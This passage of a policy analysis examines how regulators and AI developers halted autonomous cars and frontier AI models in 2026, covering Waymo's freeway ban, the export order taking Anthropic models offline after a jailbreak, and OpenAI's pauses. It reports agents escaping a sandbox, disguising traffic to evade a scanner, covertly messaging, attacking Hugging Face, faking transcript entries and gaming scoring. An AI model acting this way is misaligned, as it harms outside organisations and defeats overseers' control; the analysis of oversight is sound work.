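The new rules also require a company to test ordinary cars for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them. Completing the driverless miles without a serious crash would rule out only serious-crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles. A defect as rare as Cruise's would almost certainly go unnoticed until the cars were in public use.

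### Waymo's ban from the freeways

The DMV used the new powers on Waymo in November 2026. Waymo had begun carrying passengers on California freeways a year earlier. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides in several cities because its cars were driving into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Its recall report described more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Waymo's cars returned to the freeways in July, and the company expanded its service in the state in August (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026).

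California's DMV had approved the larger service area, and on August 14 the California Public Utilities Commission approved an updated passenger safety plan for it in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries there. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on November 11, but the public didn't learn of this until November 17. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that the DMV was reacting to a pattern, as the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the problems in May.

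The freeway restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo's cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets. More than 1,000 operate in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), so a full suspension would have affected far more people than Cruise's did in 2023.

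There is a technical case for withdrawing the cars only from freeways. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins explained that Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help when they don't understand a situation, but even a short delay matters at 70 miles per hour. However, the same software drives on city streets, where police officers also direct traffic. Waymo has since filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision involving an officer, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. A freeway-only withdrawal therefore suited the construction-zone problem but not the failure to follow officers' signals.

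Waymo also took its cars off freeways in other states, where the California DMV has no authority. The company said it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A local regulator can sometimes stop a system nationally if the operator uses the same software everywhere and doesn't want to defend a known fault elsewhere.

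Waymo claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. If that holds on freeways, the ban could reduce safety by moving passengers into cars with human drivers. But the figure covers all kinds of roads, and Waymo had been driving on freeways for only about a year, with a break. A company can have a good overall crash rate and still handle particular situations badly, and construction workers on a closed lane bear that risk.

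To return to the freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it filed the recalls, and its cars were still off the freeways on November 23. The corrections it made before July had not prevented the incidents in November, so a description of the next software update would be weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if the new software drove through a large random sample of freeway construction sites without entering a closed lane. Waymo could gather at least some of that evidence with safety drivers behind the wheel, provided it counted as a failure every time a driver had to intervene.

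## The United States order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

California's DMV could suspend Cruise and restrict Waymo because both companies needed its permits. The US government doesn't license AI models, so when officials wanted to stop two of them in June 2026, they used export controls, which limit what American companies may send abroad. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to them. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

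Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Only a small number of trusted partners received it, for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like hacking. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.

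### From Amazon's finding to the shutdown

Anthropic confirms that researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors, found a jailbreak within days of the June 9 release. It also confirms that Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The account of how the finding reached the government relies on unnamed sources. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. Jassy also said that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. The Decoder, citing Axios, adds that at least five other companies contacted officials, and that the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

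Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role when a House committee asked him in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks.

The letter itself is better documented. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy. Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did so without one. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

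Both models were offline by 10 p.m. An unnamed US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick answered that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). If the official is right, the letter was meant to cause the global shutdown.

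### One report as the trigger

The letter gave a broader reason than the jailbreak. Officials feared that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had apparently distrusted Anthropic for some time. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for the first Mythos model. One of those it added was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, so Amazon's finding may only have settled a decision that officials were already leaning towards.

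Other reports said a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that this claim has a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it.

The order also came during an open feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. The security concern could still be valid, but without a published standard, outsiders can't check whether the government would have treated another company the same way.

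Amazon's test did not sample live operations, and neither side has given a failure rate. Those gaps matter little if a single failure is enough to trigger a suspension. The two sides disagree about what the jailbreak unlocked.

Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no special capability. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also says it sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so a jailbreak can get past them without producing anything dangerous. Anthropic thinks that happened here. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

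This is a good answer to the claim that Amazon's result was itself dangerous, but a weaker one to the worry about what else might get through. Fable has Mythos-level skills that a less capable model writing the same code lacks. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those skills, and someone had found a gap in them within three days. The useful test would have been whether the same technique could get anything more serious out of Fable. Anthropic says it didn't. Kessler said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but outsiders have only his word for what those assessments found about Fable.

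Records of ordinary use could also have supplied some evidence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company required customers' Fable data to be kept for 30 days. An auditor with access could have searched the three days of records for Amazon's technique and learned whether anyone had used it in an attack.

Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way of rating how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Until there is one, nobody can say whether the June order was a false stop. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a scale that asks four things about a jailbreak:

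- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

A score on such a scale could serve as a trigger, though the companies would be writing the standard for their own suspensions.

### A power written for exports

The June 12 letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Kessler testified that such letters don't need the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications get. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used the power it cited, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security.

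It is doubtful that the power covers a chatbot. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable's users only receive answers from a server and never see the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that providing those answers is hardly a release, since Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

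The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice Anthropic itself has complained about. The essay counters that the rules on releases to foreigners exempt the compiled form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also notes that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in a handful of countries but applied to foreigners from every country.

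Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful. The order still took both models offline within hours, because Anthropic chose to comply rather than risk prosecution.

The order's scope doesn't fit either of the government's reasons well. Only Fable 5's safeguards had failed, so the jailbreak was no reason to suspend Mythos 5, which had few users and, by design, fewer safeguards. The fear of foreign spies does apply to Mythos 5, but it doesn't explain why American users lost access to both models.

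Still, a narrower halt would have been difficult in the first hours. The invoice auditor could take away an agent's access to supplier records because the records are stored outside the model. But Fable's hacking skill is in the same weights as everything else it can do. Only the classifiers could block that skill alone, and their reliability was in question. The other option was to limit who could use the model. A brief general halt is therefore easier to defend than one of almost three weeks.

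The order applied only to future access, not to the answers Fable had given between June 9 and June 12. Marking those answers would have helped little, because a criminal with working attack code won't wait for someone to check it before using it.

### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the US official's account in Axios, they argued that the company had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing centre, found the changes insufficient and asked for more. The agency heads then gave their approval one by one.

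On June 26 Lutnick let listed American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to have it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if the main worry was who might use it. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The controls had lasted 18 days, and the public had gone without Fable 5 for 19.

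The main technical change was a new classifier trained on Amazon's technique. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the rest may yield some information but not enough to help an attacker. The remaining cases matter because attackers can try again. If 1 percent of attempts succeeded independently of one another, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success within 69 tries. The 99 percent figure also applies only to this technique, which was already known. As a tradeoff, the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

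Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old ones too, the government must have wanted something more than strong safeguards before allowing a restart, but it never published what. On June 18, four House members from both parties had asked which criteria would restore access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

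Under the June 30 letter, Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists three commitments: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The letter defines no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promises no notice, hearing or appeal. Cruise also faced open-ended restart conditions, but it could have asked for a hearing within days.

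Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use its older models, and few businesses could have come to depend on a model that was three days old. But National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model to look for connections they might have to disable or reroute. Spencer Fane adds that an 18-day suspension falls into a gap in many contracts, between short outages that earn customers credits and long ones that might let them leave. Security teams also lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, the loss that the open letter's signatories had most reason to care about.

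### Executive Order 14409 and the secret review

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to deal with such models more gently. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers may give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before release. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or permits.

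On paper, then, the order gives nobody the power to stop a model, but Kessler linked it to his bureau's power to do so. He told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. Yet cooperating may not protect them. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

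OpenAI initially released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved customers, after a government request. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, considers the result effectively a licensing regime. He thinks the government is right to worry about catastrophic risks, but argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody knows the requirements, including the officials who apply them, and that an agency without a standard will keep refusing approval. Delay is also expensive, because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up.

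In August the White House said it would keep the review framework secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) accepts that some technical detail must stay classified. But the government has long published the key lengths that bring an encryption product under export control, while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy proposes the same division for AI, along with a maximum review period. When that period ended, the developer could release the model unless the government named a legal authority for holding it back and gave written reasons, which the developer could appeal.

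### An agency that could do less than shut a model down

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls on Congress to create a review agency with its own emergency powers. The agency would conduct a 72-hour review of any credible, acute threat and could then issue a temporary order. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish or file a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. The remedy would depend on the danger. For example, a narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring.

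Under these rules, Fable's case could have taken longer than 18 days to decide, but the model would probably have stayed online while Anthropic wrote its patch. However, a 72-hour review would have been too slow if criminals had been using the jailbreak to attack hospitals. In June the government acted about a day after Jassy's call. For attacks in progress, an AI agency would need the FAA's power to stop first and investigate afterwards, perhaps with an order that expires after 72 hours.

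Critics expect any such agency to fall under the influence of the industry or the president. Rasser replies that both dangers appeared in June without an agency, since one company's unvalidated claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. He would build on CAISI but give its leaders fixed terms and protect its budget by law. Many safety researchers consider CAISI too political to regulate anyone. Rasser agrees about CAISI as it is now, and sees that as a reason for the statute.

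Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body funded by the laboratories and supervised by the government. Its tests would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of release. Amodei wants a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral points out that Hassabis's plan would leave Commerce's export-control power unchanged. A new agency would too, unless Congress also limited what Commerce can do by letter. The R Street Institute, a think tank, already calls the June order "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any AI company that becomes inconvenient.

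## How AI developers stopped their own systems in 2026, and what outside evaluators could do

The US government took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 over a flaw that another company had found. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also halted parts of their own work because their agents had ignored instructions or broken into other organisations' systems. No outsider ordered the companies' own pauses, and each company decided when to restart. Most of the failures happened in training or tests rather than in customers' sessions.

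### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had trained a model to work alone for very long periods. After the model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, OpenAI let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. This live use exposed behaviour that the company's tests before deployment had missed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two failures. In one, a model working on a public programming contest was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest rules asked for entries on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted its entry on the website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so pausing OpenAI's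 model could not undo the spread of its idea.

In the other case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was sending and wrote in its notes that this was to avoid the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, which is another reason for an auditor to sample whole sessions rather than single actions.

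OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

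That judgement seems generous. One missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to end on a machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI also gives no counts, and it acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay. The company restored limited access several weeks before it published its account on July 20, and reported no serious circumvention since. It didn't give the date of the first failure or the length of the pause, so outsiders cannot work out how long the failure went undetected.

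### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

On the day OpenAI published that account, its staff found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI runs this test without the safeguards in its public products, to measure the most a model can do. It had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

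According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in an earlier training run began leaving messages for one another on May 12. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, along with forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal software service as a message board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. They had evidence of a failure and could have stopped the run, but apparently no rule required them to do so for this kind of failure.

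The agents' activity crashed the software service on July 4. The next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the service and took it offline. They repaired the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on July 7. But the leaders handling the incident didn't yet understand that the agents had been cooperating, so the restart depended only on software repairs, not on any change in the agents' behaviour. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

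The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. An alert inside OpenAI on July 19 led to the first halt. On July 20, OpenAI found that passwords its agents had collected matched those stolen from Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some signals and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that some of the signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have".

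Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI first ended the active ExploitGym runs and then blocked the test throughout the company. By July 23 it had reportedly shut down everything that used the model family behind most of the attack, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version, which shows that a company can control every server without knowing everywhere a model is running.

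OpenAI already had automated monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they did not cover these tests. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But its researchers improved the monitoring knowing what had happened, so this is weaker evidence of how well it would catch a new kind of failure.

### The half-hour rule and the August pauses

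OpenAI has since adopted a rule that would probably have changed the June 27 decision. A severe alert now pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By OpenAI's own account, people still have to carry out the pause, although Fortune (2026) described it as automatic. The company is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered the page.

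OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the monitoring at roughly 20 percent of that used by the work it monitors.

According to the same post, dated August 18, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters immediately after the attack, wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed this work piece by piece and let some of it resume under tighter controls. It also suspended *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error with rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

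Meanwhile, on August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, its next major model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI slowed the model's development anyway and voluntarily informed the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. To restart it, the company required stronger isolation from the internet, monitoring of all training with tools, and evidence from smaller runs that the models behaved well. These are sensible conditions, but neither the August post nor OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says what results would count as passing or names anyone outside the company who had to agree to the restart.

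One published result shows why a pass mark would help. OpenAI built decoy tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests without its safeguards. Astra never did, but the post's text doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on its failure rate.

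Astra's public release came with a live monitor, a set of classifiers that checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then review the action and continue, but in other companies' software built on the model, the task ends. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The monitor gives OpenAI alone the power to suspend live use, one task at a time.

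### The September pause and Anthropic's halts

On September 20, about three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that it had no permission to reach. This single failure led OpenAI to stop that run and then announce a pause in all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

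The Associated Press instead connected the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Agents had accessed a Medicare portal in June, but OpenAI didn't discover it until August. The two explanations are compatible, since recently learning of an old failure would have given OpenAI more reason to react strongly to a new one.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the public in mid-August that its safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Yet less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. On August 31 the company announced that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.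 It also built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's, according to Fortune.

### How long the failures went unnoticed

The published dates allow a rough comparison:

| Failure | Began | Discovered or made public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents exchange forbidden messages | May 12 | Noticed in late May, understood around July 20 | 2 weeks to notice, 10 to understand |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11 | Linked to OpenAI on July 20 | 9 days |
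| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | May | Public by September 7 | About 4 months |
| OpenAI agents access a Medicare portal | June | Discovered in August | About 2 months |
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | September 20 | Reported by September 25 | At most 5 days |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | April | Public on July 30 | Up to 4 months |

The figures for the wiki and for Anthropic measure the time until publication, so the companies may have found out earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. The September failure came to light fastest, after OpenAI had expanded its monitoring, but one case can't show that the monitoring was the reason.

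The wiki was a small German site about programming. OpenAI had meant the agents to read the internet without writing to it, but they used the site as a message board and kept posting after its administrator began deleting their pages. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that outside researchers counted roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits. A 1 percent sample would have contained about 170, so sample size doesn't explain the delay. Either nobody was checking this work for edits, or whoever checked failed to recognise them.

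Two days later, researchers identified at least 12 more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had taken unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Website owners and independent researchers can therefore be a useful second source of reports of failures, as San Bruno's police were for driverless cars. But the wiki's administrator had nobody to call who could stop the agents.

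### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack during its own investigation. Two employees of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report, which they had not seen.

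The investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. OpenAI at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and handed over 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

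METR checked the new set by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. If METR had traced all 100 messages, it could have claimed at least 97 percent with 95 percent confidence, so its conclusion is about as strong as a sample of this size allows.

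Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among these. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got each answer, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got their answers.

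The agents also experimented with falsifying their own records. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained at least one faked entry, in which the command shown was not the one the agent had run. All the fakes it found were small and easy to spot. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and scoring programs rely on. Both statements can be true if METR's transcripts are separate from those logs, but neither report establishes whether they are.

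Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so METR could not read all of this material in six days. It left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. In one case, it summarised an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model was lying to protect other agents, but acknowledged that it might have missed this. Using a model from another developer would at least have removed that concern.

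The investigation depended on OpenAI in other ways too. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It could not question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems itself. OpenAI set the period METR investigated and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

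METR also faced a subtler pressure because it hoped to be invited again. Its staff write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but certifiers that depend on their customers' fees face much the same temptation.

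The agreement also excluded any assessment of whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company had responded, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. An auditor with the power to suspend deployments would most need to judge these things. METR could explain the failure but had no say in the restart. The Decoder reported that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings.

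### Ten bad runs in 122

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, also ran into unauthorised behaviour while measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the agents went beyond their assignments and acted against "real people and organisations", according to the institute, as quoted in AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. One agent created fake online identities to gain access to secure systems.

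The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The failure rate per run is 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent.

This rate does not apply to customers' sessions. OpenAI explains that the institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the classifiers that block hacking, to measure the models' underlying ability. In OpenAI's own ExploitGym tests, the instructions and surrounding software of its public product reduced attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If they had the same effect in the British tests, the rate would fall to about 0.08 percent, and 122 runs would have about a one in ten chance of containing any failures. Tests without safeguards are therefore an efficient way to discover what a model might do, but evaluators still have to sample ordinary use to learn how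 often it happens there.

### What embedded evaluators may do

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside an AI company and have continuing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Neither pledge settled what these evaluators would be allowed to see or do.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations answered with an open letter on September 18, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but also many people who run evaluation organisations and would benefit from the work. They ask for five things:

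1. Evaluators should be independent of the company, keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods and findings and speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact only for limited reasons and for a limited time.
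4. The company must not retaliate, and funding should continue after an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

METR's investigation would not have met all of these conditions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and METR had to ask for data that a senior employee could have looked up.

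The fifth condition matters most for a sampled audit. An evaluator with a senior employee's access could read records from training and tests, where most of the failures of 2026 occurred. But the exception for customers' data could exclude much of live use from the audit, because a customer's session with an AI agent may contain bank details, medical questions or trade secrets. The letter gives no method for sampling such sessions safely. The company could remove identifying details first, but it would then be editing the records used to judge it.

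The letter's signatories don't ask for the power to stop a system. They may have judged that companies would admit observers more readily than inspectors, and a right to speak to the board could still achieve a good deal. An evaluator who had seen the June 27 alert would have had two weeks to warn OpenAI's directors before the attack on Hugging Face began. But after the agents returned to the internet on July 8, only three days were left. A report to the board could easily have come too late, even if the directors had taken it seriously.

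On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. Signing was voluntary and nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it gives auditors no legal remedy if a company ignores them.

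OpenAI's November contracts with four outside assessors are more concrete. They give the assessors access to the company's monitoring systems, so an assessor may be able to check whether those systems catch what they should. That would be close to an indirect audit of live use. But the reported terms include no right to sample customers' sessions or to halt anything.

Brundage and colleagues go further on live use by proposing that auditors combine occasional deep assessments with continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly, including how a model behaves when customers' software calls it. They also define four *AI Assurance Levels* for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The first level is the best current practice. The second, which they recommend that leading developers adopt soon, requires more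 access and less trust in the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

METR had unusually deep access when it investigated one incident, but it still relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. An audit at a higher level would verify such assurances independently, which would make its findings a firmer basis for a suspension. But the levels measure confidence and give the auditor no authority over the company. If a finding lapsed, the model would keep running without a valid audit, and it would be up to customers, insurers or regulators to object.

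## Powers to stop a frontier model in European law and in California's plan

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) against providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It may demand information about a model, test it, and tell the provider to restrict or withdraw it. California has no comparable power yet. A state report of November 2026 recommends one, but the legislature has not voted on it. Under both the European law and the Californian plan, an outside auditor could report a dangerous frontier model but would need an official to stop it.

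### From a suspicion to a restriction in the EU

The Commission acts through its AI Office. The strictest rules cover models with *systemic risk*, whose capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must test it for dangers, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

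The AI Office can learn of a suspected problem from the provider's own incident report, a complaint against the provider by a company that builds on its model, or a national authority's request that the Commission use its powers. The voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

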